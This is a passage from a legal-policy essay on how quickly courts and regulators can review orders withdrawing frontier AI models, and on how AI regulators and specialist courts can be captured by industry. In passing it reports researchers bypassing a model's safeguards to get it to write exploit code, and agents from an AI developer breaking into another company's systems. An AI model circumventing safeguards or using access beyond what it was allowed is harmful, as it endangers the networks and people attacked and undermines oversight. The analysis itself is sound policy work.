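By the time a court annuls the finding behind a ban, the developer may have released several newer models. OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026) and its successor 75 days later, on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, gaps of 84 and 69 days. Courts and regulators can therefore reasonably measure the speed of their procedures against a new leading model every ten weeks or so.

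### Counting from end to end

Court statistics usually cover only one stage of a dispute. The General Court's average of 16 months runs from filing to judgment, so it leaves out the regulator's investigation and any appeal. Parties appealed 26% of General Court decisions in 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. If an appeal takes 17 months, about three in four disputes would end after 16 months in court and the rest would last about 33, for an average of about 20. A dispute over a developer's main product would probably be among the longer ones.

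A better count of the procedure's length starts when somebody first reports the problem and ends when the first body has carried out the last judgment. It includes investigation, decision, referral of any question to another body, review, appeal, return to the first body, and the time between these stages. In the flight-delay case, the Warsaw court's question took 83 days to reach the Court of Justice, which is longer than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

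The first stage alone can last longer than a model stays current. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By 6 December, almost five months after the break-in, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, according to Stanciuc, and OpenAI had released two new leading models.

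### One withdrawal in four designs

Suppose someone reports that a model helps unskilled criminals break into hospital networks, and the parties dispute whether the model must be taken off the market. The table gives a fast and a slow case for each design, in months.

| Stage (fast / slow) | Regulator, then generalist court | Private suit with referral to the regulator | National case with preliminary reference | Regulator, then specialist tribunal and courts |
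|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and decision | 3 / 20 | none | 3 / 20 | 3 / 20 |
| First court or tribunal | 16 / 28 | 3 / 12 | 3 / 12 | 4 / 17 |
| Answer from another body | none | 4 / 40 | 17 / 35 | none |
| Judgment after the answer | none | 3 / 6 | 3 / 6 | none |
| Appeal | 0 / 17 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 38 |
| Return to the first body | 0 / 8 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 8 |
| **Total** | **19 / 73** | **10 / 78** | **26 / 93** | **7 / 83** |
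| Who bears the wait unless a judge intervenes | Developer | Public | Depends on national law | Depends on the statute |

The fast cases assume that nobody appeals. They allow ten weeks for testing and two weeks for the developer to respond. The 16 and 17 months are the average lengths of proceedings at the two EU courts. One of the four-month periods is the Commission's target for competition opinions, and the other is the time limit for ACER's board of appeal.

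Most of the slow figures come from single cases:

- The 20 months run from the earliest conduct that Italy's regulator penalised to its fine on OpenAI.
- The 28 months are the time the General Court took to reject Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large online platform, from July 2023 to November 2025.
- The Iowa telephone companies had waited 40 months for the FCC when one of them asked the judge to take the questions back.
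- The 35 months come from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.
- Clearview's first appeal took 17 months, and the later ones have taken 38 so far.
- The patent office took eight months to decide Emotional Perception's returned application.

The other figures for national and American courts are assumptions. The table leaves out most of the time parties may take to file, which could add about four months to the first design.

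Some of the designs need adjusting to fit current law. In the private suit, the hospital asks a court to order the model off the market, because damages alone would leave it on sale. The third design concerns a chatbot built on another company's model, because national authorities supervise such chatbots. The fourth needs an appeal board, which the AI Office doesn't have.

If a new model came out every ten weeks, fast disputes would last three releases with a tribunal, four with a referral, eight with direct review and eleven with a preliminary reference. Slow disputes would take from six to almost eight years. Few disputes would be slow at every stage, though *Intel* took twice as long.

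The choice of design matters most for disputes that end early. The tribunal is faster than direct review only because of its deadline. If it took 17 months instead of four, its fast case would take 20 months, one more than direct review. A ruling can still be useful after a newer model appears, because developers often keep selling older models.

### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, outlines a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a waiting period after a company trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities". For perhaps 60 to 90 days, the company could not use that model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could then make the period much longer. The rule would not stop the company from selling the model.

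A 12-week investigation just fits into 90 days, but none of the four designs would produce a final judgment in that time. A developer that denied its model was "significantly" stronger would have waited the full 90 days before a court decided. The proposal partly avoids this problem by making waiting the default, so the period starts without a regulator having to prove anything, and the developer bears the burden of the delay.

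A waiting period may slow AI development only modestly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive about four months later, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and favors a longer wait. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither is an independent check on the other.

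Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this wait hopelessly inadequate as a safety measure. Fourteen days is also too short for an outside body to complete the investigation in the table.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training through a "well-defined administrative process". Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. If Lifland is right, the statute should at least say who settles disputes during the waiting period. It could require the agency to publish its test results before extending that period, and give the developer a hearing before an independent panel within 30 days.

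### Interim relief

When a final judgment comes too late, the ruling on interim relief often decides who wins in practice. If the withdrawal order stays in force in the meantime, the developer loses sales and its customers lose access to the product. Suspending the order exposes the public to harm if the regulator was right.

In the EU, challenging a decision in court does not by itself suspend it, but Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the court do so. Article 279 lets the court order any other interim measure it considers necessary. To obtain either, a developer must pass three tests. It must have at least one serious argument against the decision, but need not show that it will probably win. The matter must be urgent, meaning that the developer would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. Finally, the developer's interest in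 the measure must outweigh the interest in applying the decision immediately.

The American test, from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), requires a stronger case on the merits. The developer must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that relief is in the public interest. An American judge can act within days by issuing a temporary restraining order. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period.

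Lost sales are the obvious harm, but EU judges usually treat financial loss as reparable unless it threatens the company's survival or would permanently damage its market position. A very large developer would struggle to show either. American courts also start from the rule that financial loss is reparable, but they disagree about whether that holds when the government's legal immunity prevents the company from ever recovering the money.

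In 1986 the American judge Richard Posner put the whole comparison into a formula. Let P be the chance that the order is unlawful, D the developer's irreparable loss if it stays in force, and H the public's irreparable loss if the judge suspends it. The judge should suspend the order if

P × D > (1 − P) × H

Suppose P is 40%, D is €50 million and H is €25 million. The left side is €20 million and the right side €15 million, so the judge should suspend the order.

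The formula can mislead in a case about a dangerous product, because an order can be unlawful even when the danger is real. The developer might have a 40% chance of winning only because nobody showed it the test results. If the model is 90% likely to be dangerous, the public's expected loss is 0.9 × €25 million, or €22.5 million, and the order should stay in force. A judge should therefore estimate separately how likely the order is to be lawful and how likely the finding is to be true.

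### Harm when the technical facts are in dispute

Judges rarely settle a scientific dispute at the interim stage. In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales, and the navy denied that its sonar had injured any. The Supreme Court held that the navy's need for realistic training outweighed the injury even if it was irreparable, without deciding who was right about the whales.

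EU judges have tended to choose the outcome that exposes fewer people to a possible danger. In 1999 the court's president refused Pfizer's request to suspend the ban on its antibiotic, putting public health ahead of the company's losses. In 2013 Germany wanted to keep its own limits on several toxic substances in toys because it considered them safer than the EU's limits. The president granted interim relief because the science was too complex to settle at that stage and children's health was at stake. A year later, the General Court rejected Germany's case on arsenic, antimony and mercury.

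Amazon's case suggests that the same caution extends to online services. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of its advertisements that would have revealed confidential information. Six months later the Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but he gave more weight to the risk of delaying the law's protection for years. A developer challenging a withdrawal order would probably face the same argument.

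AI disputes differ from these because engineers can often test the disputed claim in days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what followed the US government's order of 12 June. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic then ran the exploit task on eight other models, including several older and weaker ones, and all of them could do it. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and government testers examined the safeguards. The government lifted the order after 18 days.

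That is the developer's own account, but a judge would be right to request the comparison with other models. Suspending an order harms the public only to the extent that the disputed model adds to the danger from what criminals can already get elsewhere. A judge could give both sides a week to run the same task on the same models, then rule based on the results.

The judge can also suspend a ban in part or on conditions. In June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again four days before it lifted the order. A court could similarly allow sales to vetted customers, or keep the model on sale with a stricter filter.

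### What has worked elsewhere

Courts can rule much faster when they put a case on an urgent track. ByteDance, which owned TikTok, challenged its status as a "gatekeeper" under the EU's Digital Markets Act, and the General Court ruled in eight months. At that speed, the fast-case estimate for direct review would fall from 19 months to 11. In *Wightman* (2018), the Court of Justice took 68 days to answer whether Britain could cancel its notice to leave the EU, but that question was purely legal, so the judges had no tests to examine.

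But an appeal can prolong a dispute even when the first stage is fast. The General Court took about nine months to annul the ban on Tetra Laval's merger, and the Commission's appeal then took another two years.

By statute, the American patent office must finish re-examining a patent within a year of opening the proceeding, or within 18 months for good cause, and it nearly always meets that deadline. But it can take about six months to decide whether to open the proceeding. A drafter should count the deadline from the day somebody files the request. Otherwise, the regulator can do more of its work before the deadline starts to run.

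If the European Commission misses its deadline for reviewing a merger, the companies may go ahead by default. This gives the Commission a strong reason to decide on time, but companies in difficult cases often spend months in talks with officials before they formally notify the merger. Automatic approval would be dangerous for a new AI model, because a regulator short of engineers could miss the deadline and approve a model it hadn't tested. Amodei's waiting period has a safer default, at least while the wait lasts.

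**Orders that expire.** An expiry date leads to a fresh look at an order only if the regulator needs new evidence to renew it. In 2019 the Commission ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop using certain exclusive contracts for up to three years while it investigated. A year later, it replaced the order with promises from the company. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all close chemical relatives of fentanyl in 2018, because makers kept altering the molecule to escape bans on single drugs. The ban was supposed to last two years, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2025.

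**Rulings that outlast one model.** The fentanyl ban solved the problem of replacement products by covering a whole class. Courts can similarly settle a legal question for later models by deciding it after the original dispute has ended. In *Kingdomware v. United States* (2016), the US Supreme Court ruled on contracts that the parties had already completed, because two years was too short for full review and the question would come up again. In *Wunenburger* (2007), the Court of Justice let a case continue so that an EU institution would not repeat an unlawful practice. By contrast, a factual finding, such as that 13 of 20 volunteers broke into a network, applies only to the model they used.

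A statute could combine several of these remedies:

> An order to withdraw a model takes effect at once and ends after 90 days. The regulator may renew it for 90 days at a time, but each renewal must be based on a new test of the version the developer wants to sell. If the developer asks, the court decides within 14 days whether to suspend or narrow the order. After an order ends, the court still decides any question of law that is likely to arise again.

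A ninety-day suspension order lasts long enough for one careful test and about as long as the gap between model releases. If the regulator does not renew the order in time, the model returns to the market, so the legislature should also give the regulator enough staff to repeat the tests.

### What speed costs

Critics of fast procedures can point to evidence that speed leads to worse decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2012 on the deadlines Congress set for the FDA's review of new drugs. Approvals piled up just before the deadline, and those drugs later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings, than drugs approved at other times. The deadlines were not assigned at random, so harder cases may explain part of the difference. An AI regulator with a 90-day limit could face the same pressure in the last week.

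Judges also face time pressure. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or leave the American market. It ruled a week after hearing the arguments and two days before the law took effect. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote that he was less certain than he would have liked. The president then repeatedly postponed enforcement, so ruling that quickly achieved little.

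The June order against Anthropic was faster than any of the four designs, and few people took part in it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the company said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. In a letter, the government then set the terms for lifting the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that the government may reimpose the restrictions. No court ruled on these conditions before the order ended. Anthropic admits that its new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests, but the affected programmers had no say in the process.

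Short deadlines also favour large developers, which can have lawyers and engineers working on a reply the same day. A hospital or small company that builds on the model may not hear of the case until it is over.

A legislator can limit the drawbacks of fast rulings by reserving them for decisions that are easy to reverse. A judge who suspends an order for two weeks on incomplete evidence can correct any mistake when the two weeks end, and needs to hear only from the regulator, the developer and perhaps one customer. A ruling on what "reasonable and adequate" safeguards means will bind every developer for years, so hospitals, researchers and smaller companies should have time to comment. The court can take a year to decide that question without keeping any model off the market, provided it has already ruled on the order.

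## Guarding regulators and specialist courts against capture

An AI regulator or specialist court will hear from large developers far more often than from anyone else, and over time this can steer it away from its legal purpose. Such capture happens mostly through contacts that are legal and often useful, and rarely involves bribery.

### Five channels and their signs

A regulator needs facts that only companies have. In a 2011 study of 90 American rules on toxic air pollution, Wendy Wagner and two colleagues reported that industry had contacted the EPA informally about 170 times as often as public-interest groups before the agency published its proposals. By the time the public could comment, the agency had already heard one side's account of what was technically possible.

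Staff move between regulators and companies. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents were of lower quality. An AI regulator can't simply ban such moves, because few qualified people lack ties to a developer.

Companies that are often in court learn how the judges think. Dreyfuss (1989), in *The Federal Circuit*, adds that these companies can choose which cases to press and slowly move the law towards their goal. For example, a developer might settle generously with a patient whose medical records clearly leaked, then fight a similar claim from someone with weaker evidence. The resulting precedent would apply to claimants with strong evidence as well as those with weak evidence.

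Control of appointments matters more on a specialist court than on a general one. Many groups with different concerns compete to influence who becomes a general judge, but few people outside an industry care who sits on a court that hears only its cases. A judge's political party may not reveal much about the industry's influence. *Expertise, Ideology, and Dissent* (2025) finds that ideology plays some role at the Federal Circuit, the American court for patent appeals, but seems to mean something different there than on other courts.

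Specialists can also come to share an outlook without anyone lobbying them. *Does familiarity breed contempt among judges deciding patent cases?* describes the worry that a patent court's importance depends on strong patents and that its judges spend their time with patent lawyers.

Each channel leaves signs that an outsider can look for, though each sign may have an innocent explanation:

| Channel | Sign | Innocent explanation |
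|---|---|---|
| Information | Decisions rest on tests that only companies ran | Nobody else has access to the model |
| Staff | Officials who later joined a company had treated it more leniently than their colleagues did | They handled its stronger cases |
| Repeat litigants | Companies settle just before judgment when they seem likely to lose | Settling saves both sides money |
| Appointments | Most appointees have worked for the same side | Few other people are qualified |
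| Shared outlook | Higher courts keep rejecting what the specialists consider settled | The higher courts misunderstand the field |

### The Commerce Court

In June 1910, the US Congress created the Commerce Court to hear all challenges to orders of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator in the *Abilene* case. Members of Congress were calling for the court's abolition within months, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Commerce Court, 1910-1913*. The court reversed many of the Commission's orders, and the encyclopedia entry *Commerce, Court of* describes it as appearing "unduly solicitous for railroad interests". In 1912 the House of Representatives impeached one of its five judges, Robert Archbald, who had sought coal deals from railways with cases before the court. The Senate removed him in January 1913, and the court closed that December.

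The evidence that the Commerce Court was captured is weaker than its reputation suggests. The Supreme Court overturned many of its decisions, which supports the critics. But Karst (1986), in *Commerce Court*, notes that Democrats in Congress saw the court as a threat to railway regulation, so they had a reason to attack it whether or not the judges were biased. Archbald's dealings were the corruption of one judge, which can happen in any court. The presiding judge, Martin Knapp, had come from the Interstate Commerce Commission rather than from a railway.

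Generalist judges had not been tougher on the railways either. By a common count, the railways won 15 of the 16 rate cases that the Supreme Court decided between 1887 and 1905.

### The Federal Circuit

Congress gave the Federal Circuit nearly all patent appeals in 1982 because the regional appeals courts had treated patents so differently. Dreyfuss cites figures from 1945 to 1957 showing that the appeals court in Chicago was almost four times as likely to enforce a patent as the one in New York.

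Patent owners then began to win more often. Atkinson, Marco and Turner (2008), in *The Economics of a Centralized Judiciary*, cite an estimate that a trial court's chance of upholding a patent rose by 26 percentage points in 1982. They found weak evidence that the law became more uniform. The gap between the regions most and least favourable to patents fell from 52 points to 25.

A higher win rate for patent owners does not by itself show that judges have changed. Suppose judges always uphold sound patents and cancel unsound ones. If 100 patents come to trial and 40 are sound, owners win 40% of the cases. If the law then becomes clearer and the owners of 40 unsound patents give up before trial, owners win 40 cases out of 60, or 67%, even though judges decide exactly as before.

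In this case, however, the judges probably did change. Henry and Turner (2006), in *The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit’s Impact on Patent Litigation*, found that patent owners became more likely to appeal trial courts' findings of invalidity after the new court was created. Extra appeals tend to be weaker, so if the judges had not changed, the new court should have upheld more of those findings, but it upheld fewer.

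Other findings suggest that the court did not simply serve patent owners. Henry and Turner found that it was no less willing than its predecessors to uphold rulings of non-infringement. *Across Five Eras* (Henry and Turner, 2016) found that the rate at which courts found infringement fell around 1991. Trial judges with more experience of patent cases were less likely to rule for the owner, which counts against the idea that experience makes judges more sympathetic to owners.

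The Federal Circuit's leaning has also varied over time. In 2006 and 2007, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected two Federal Circuit rules that had favoured patent owners, one on injunctions and one on obvious inventions. Law360's *Fed. Circ. Patent Decisions In 2024* (2025) reports that one lawyer's index of the court's friendliness to patents fell to its lowest level since it began in 2018. Patents are still much more likely to survive than in the 1970s, according to *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026).

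Dreyfuss accepts that the early court leaned towards patent owners but doubts that they had captured it. National policy had become more favourable to patents, and the court's founders had openly hoped it would encourage innovation. The regional courts had also weakened the statutory presumption that patents are valid. If those courts had been cancelling too many patents, some of the rise in patent owners' win rate brought decisions closer to the law. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the win rate should have been.

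She also distinguishes between balanced and imbalanced courts. Patent cases often have rich companies on both sides, and a large manufacturer can't predict whether it will next sue or be sued. The risk of capture is greater where one side appears constantly and the other is poor or badly organised. An earlier patent court heard only disputes between applicants and the patent office, and a 1977 study concluded that specialisation had changed the court's policies.

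A tribunal that heard only developers' appeals against an AI regulator would resemble that earlier court, though the regulator would probably defend its decisions harder than the patent office did. Independent engineers could check such a tribunal for bias by assessing a random sample of its cases without knowing who had won. If the tribunal were captured, its mistakes would mostly favour developers.

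### Whether generalist courts correct captured regulators

The legal scholar Thomas Merrill argued in 1997 that American judges began reviewing agencies more closely in the late 1960s, and let more environmental and consumer groups sue, because they believed that industries had captured the agencies and that courts could correct this. Judges lost confidence that they could do so in the 1980s, as scholars argued that organised interests influence every institution, including courts.

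*State Farm* shows that the remedy can work, since the Supreme Court made the regulator reconsider dropping a safety rule that car makers disliked. But the company that sued was one of the country's largest car insurers, which pays when drivers get hurt. The people whom airbags would save could hardly have sued, because they did not yet know they would need them.

Courts can do least about a captured regulator when it does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges normally may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The EU AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about its developer, but it gives no such right to a hospital that the model harms. If the Office ignored a dangerous model, it might never make a decision that anyone could challenge.

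A regulator's file can also hide capture from a judge. If companies supplied all the evidence in the file, that evidence will support the regulator's decision, and a court that asks only whether the decision was reasonable will uphold it.

Well-funded parties can choose the cases and sometimes the judge. The fishing companies in *Loper Bright* had lawyers from a movement that had long wanted to end *Chevron* deference. *Forum Crowding* describes how a quirk in assigning cases let patent owners guarantee that Alan Albright, a judge in Texas, would hear their lawsuits. He received more than 800 patent cases in 2021, nearly a quarter of the national total, even though he was a generalist judge and not on a specialist court. Random assignment of judges would have prevented this concentration.

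### Political control and the EPA's advisers

Control by politicians differs from capture by industry in that it produces sudden reversals after elections, while industry influence tends to survive them. An elected government is entitled to decide, within the law, how much risk the public should accept, but it has no authority to change what a test found. Political control can also lead a regulator to treat similar companies differently because one has criticised the government, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case.

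The EPA's advisory committees show how political control can affect the evidence courts rely on. A judge who can't assess the science behind a pollution limit can still ask whether the agency followed its expert committees' advice. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) reports that courts give heavy weight to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). But if the agency has picked advisers who will agree with it, their advice no longer gives the judge an independent check on the agency.

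In April 2026 the EPA appointed an entirely new Science Advisory Board, which advises the agency on the science behind its main policies. The Biden administration had replaced all the members in 2021, as had the first Trump administration before it. Foley Hoag warns that repeated replacements may lead courts to doubt the advisers' objectivity and defer to them less.

EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026) lists a chair and 36 members. Of the members, 21 are listed with universities, and only five work for makers of chemicals, pesticides or oil. But five of the 36 also sit on the committee that reviews chemical assessments, and of these, two work for the chemical manufacturers Chemours and Dow, two for consultancies and one for a university. A whole board can therefore have a different balance from the small group that handles a particular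 question.

None of this shows that the new advice will be wrong, and industrial chemists know things that academics do not. A stronger sign of political control would be a committee reversing its advice after new appointments, without new evidence.

Officials can also use conflict-of-interest rules to shape a committee. In 2017 the EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from serving as advisers, while industry employees remained eligible. Federal courts ruled against the policy in 2020 because the agency had not properly explained it. Generalist judges were useful here because they did not need scientific training to see that the explanation was inadequate.

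### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court greatly increased the president's control over regulators. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Court held by six votes to three that this restriction was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected members of such commissions since 1935.

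The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it. Under this reasoning, making binding rules for companies, judging cases inside an agency and suing on the government's behalf all count as executive power. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, citing its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

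The ruling makes regulators answer more directly to an elected president, which strengthens the case for deferring to them on policy choices. But it also means a commissioner can lose her job for publishing an unwelcome test result, so judges have more reason to check who made a technical finding. The Harvard test of agency expertise would help them do so.

Congress can still require a quorum of commissioners, or a supermajority vote that needs minority-party support. These rules make it harder to push through a biased decision, but they do little to prevent deliberate inaction. A president who opposed AI regulation could dismiss enough commissioners to stop the agency from acting.

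The Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect judges on courts such as the Tax Court, who lack life tenure, from dismissal by the president. The independence of an American AI tribunal of that kind would therefore be uncertain from the start. Congress could avoid this problem by giving the cases to ordinary federal judges, whom the president can't dismiss.

Some people want to avoid a government regulator altogether. Gadinis prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). According to Stan, the developers first wanted federal oversight (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan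 a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Their model is FINRA, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, but a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve most of its rules and can review its penalties. An AI body without a public overseer would be free of the president's control but subject to the industry's. An overseer like the SEC would probably bring it back under the president's influence, because *Slaughter* makes it doubtful that commissioners are protected from dismissal. Public test results and review by independent courts would matter in either case.

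### Who writes the standards for AI

Developers already influence how courts will judge them, because they often write the first workable definition of compliance. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, by the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (Just Security, June 2026), describes how this happens. Legislators require a system to be "accurate" or "robust" and leave the details to standards bodies. The European bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, so companies have had to write their own definitions. When a system harms someone, those definitions may be the only benchmark a court has.

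Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to detect fraud, and the supplier's manual says it is acceptable to wrongly flag 5% of honest claimants. If a claimant sues and no public standard exists, the judge may ask whether the system stayed below 5%, in which case the supplier will have set the limit for its own product. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm with no published error limit and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud.

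This is a prediction about AI cases, and the article cites no judgment under the AI Act that has adopted a company's definition. A judge could reject the 5% limit after hearing from a neutral expert. The article still proposes a good test for drafters, which is whether a regulator can compare a system with something other than the company's own choices.

Official standards would not solve the problem if industry wrote them too. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised) is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) describes large technology firms as "in the driving seat" in writing these standards. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but the European Ombudsman, an official watchdog, shares part of its concern. On 27 November,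 the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for a more open process.

Courts can correct some of this. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (2016) that it may interpret harmonised standards, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest required access to several of them. But judges would find it much harder to notice that a standard omits an important test than to interpret its text.

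### The scientific panel's conflict rules

The AI Office's main source of outside expertise is the scientific panel. Article 68 of the AI Act requires the panel's members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must act impartially, take no instructions and publicly declare their interests. The AI Office must manage any conflicts of interest.

These rules would exclude a developer's current employee, but the article does not say how long a former employee must wait before serving. It also does not say whether a grant or free computing time for a member's laboratory would disqualify the member. A declaration should cover the past five years and include the laboratory's funding. A member with a link to one developer should also stay out of cases about its close competitors, because a finding against a competitor could benefit the developer.

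The rules give the panel less protection from the Commission, which chooses the members and decides whether to renew their two-year terms. If the panel supports a decision to withdraw a model, the Commission will cite that support in court. The General Court should then ask who selected the experts for that case. Choosing them at random from the qualified members would prevent the Commission from picking those most likely to agree with it.

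### What the safeguards can do

Giving specialist judges other kinds of cases helps prevent capture only if those cases expose them to other interests. The Federal Circuit also hears disputes about trade, government contracts and veterans' benefits, but it still became more favourable to patent owners. Dreyfuss wanted it to think more broadly about competition law, where judges see what patents cost other companies. An AI tribunal should likewise hear claims from people and businesses harmed by AI systems, as well as developers' appeals.

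**Rotating judges.** The Commerce Court's judges were due to move on to general appeals courts, but Congress abolished the court before rotation produced much evidence. Rotation brings in outsiders, but later evidence suggests it may also make specialists less willing to correct people they know. *If You Can’t Beat ’Em, Join ’Em?*, by Lemley and Miller, examines trial judges who had temporarily sat on the Federal Circuit. In disputes about what a patent's words cover, that court later found errors in 15.7% of these judges' cases, compared with 33.1% for judges who had never sat there, according to Written Description (2014). Lemley and Miller think personal relationships explain the gap better than learning does.

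**Staggered terms.** If one third of an advisory board's seats expire every two years, a new government can't replace everyone at once. Staggered terms can't stop legislators from abolishing a body, as Congress did with the Commerce Court, which had them. Members also need protection against early dismissal, which *Slaughter* has made unreliable for American commissions. European lawmakers could still stagger terms on the scientific panel and limit each member to a single six-year term, so that no one needs to please the Commission to be reappointed.

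Disclosing meetings, funding and previous employers lets outsiders look for the signs of capture in the table. Disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest, and it helps only if someone has the time and knowledge to use the information.

A campaign group can give judges arguments that neither the regulator nor the company wants to make, as Privacy International could when it intervened in the Clearview case. EU consumer organisations can sue companies over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers, but a technical case may cost more than they can afford. Legislators could fund such cases with a small levy on developers. A body separate from the regulator should distribute the money, since groups may hesitate to criticise a regulator that funds them.

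Access to developers' records deserves priority because most of the other safeguards depend on it. Without the records, even a well-funded campaign group can only argue about the developer's own summary, and even an impartial judge can't tell what the summary leaves out.

The EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, is a useful model. A person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The directive compensates only individuals, so a hospital could not use it to sue over a break-in. A national legislator could extend the same rule to organisations, and let the judge appoint an independent engineer to inspect records that contain trade secrets.
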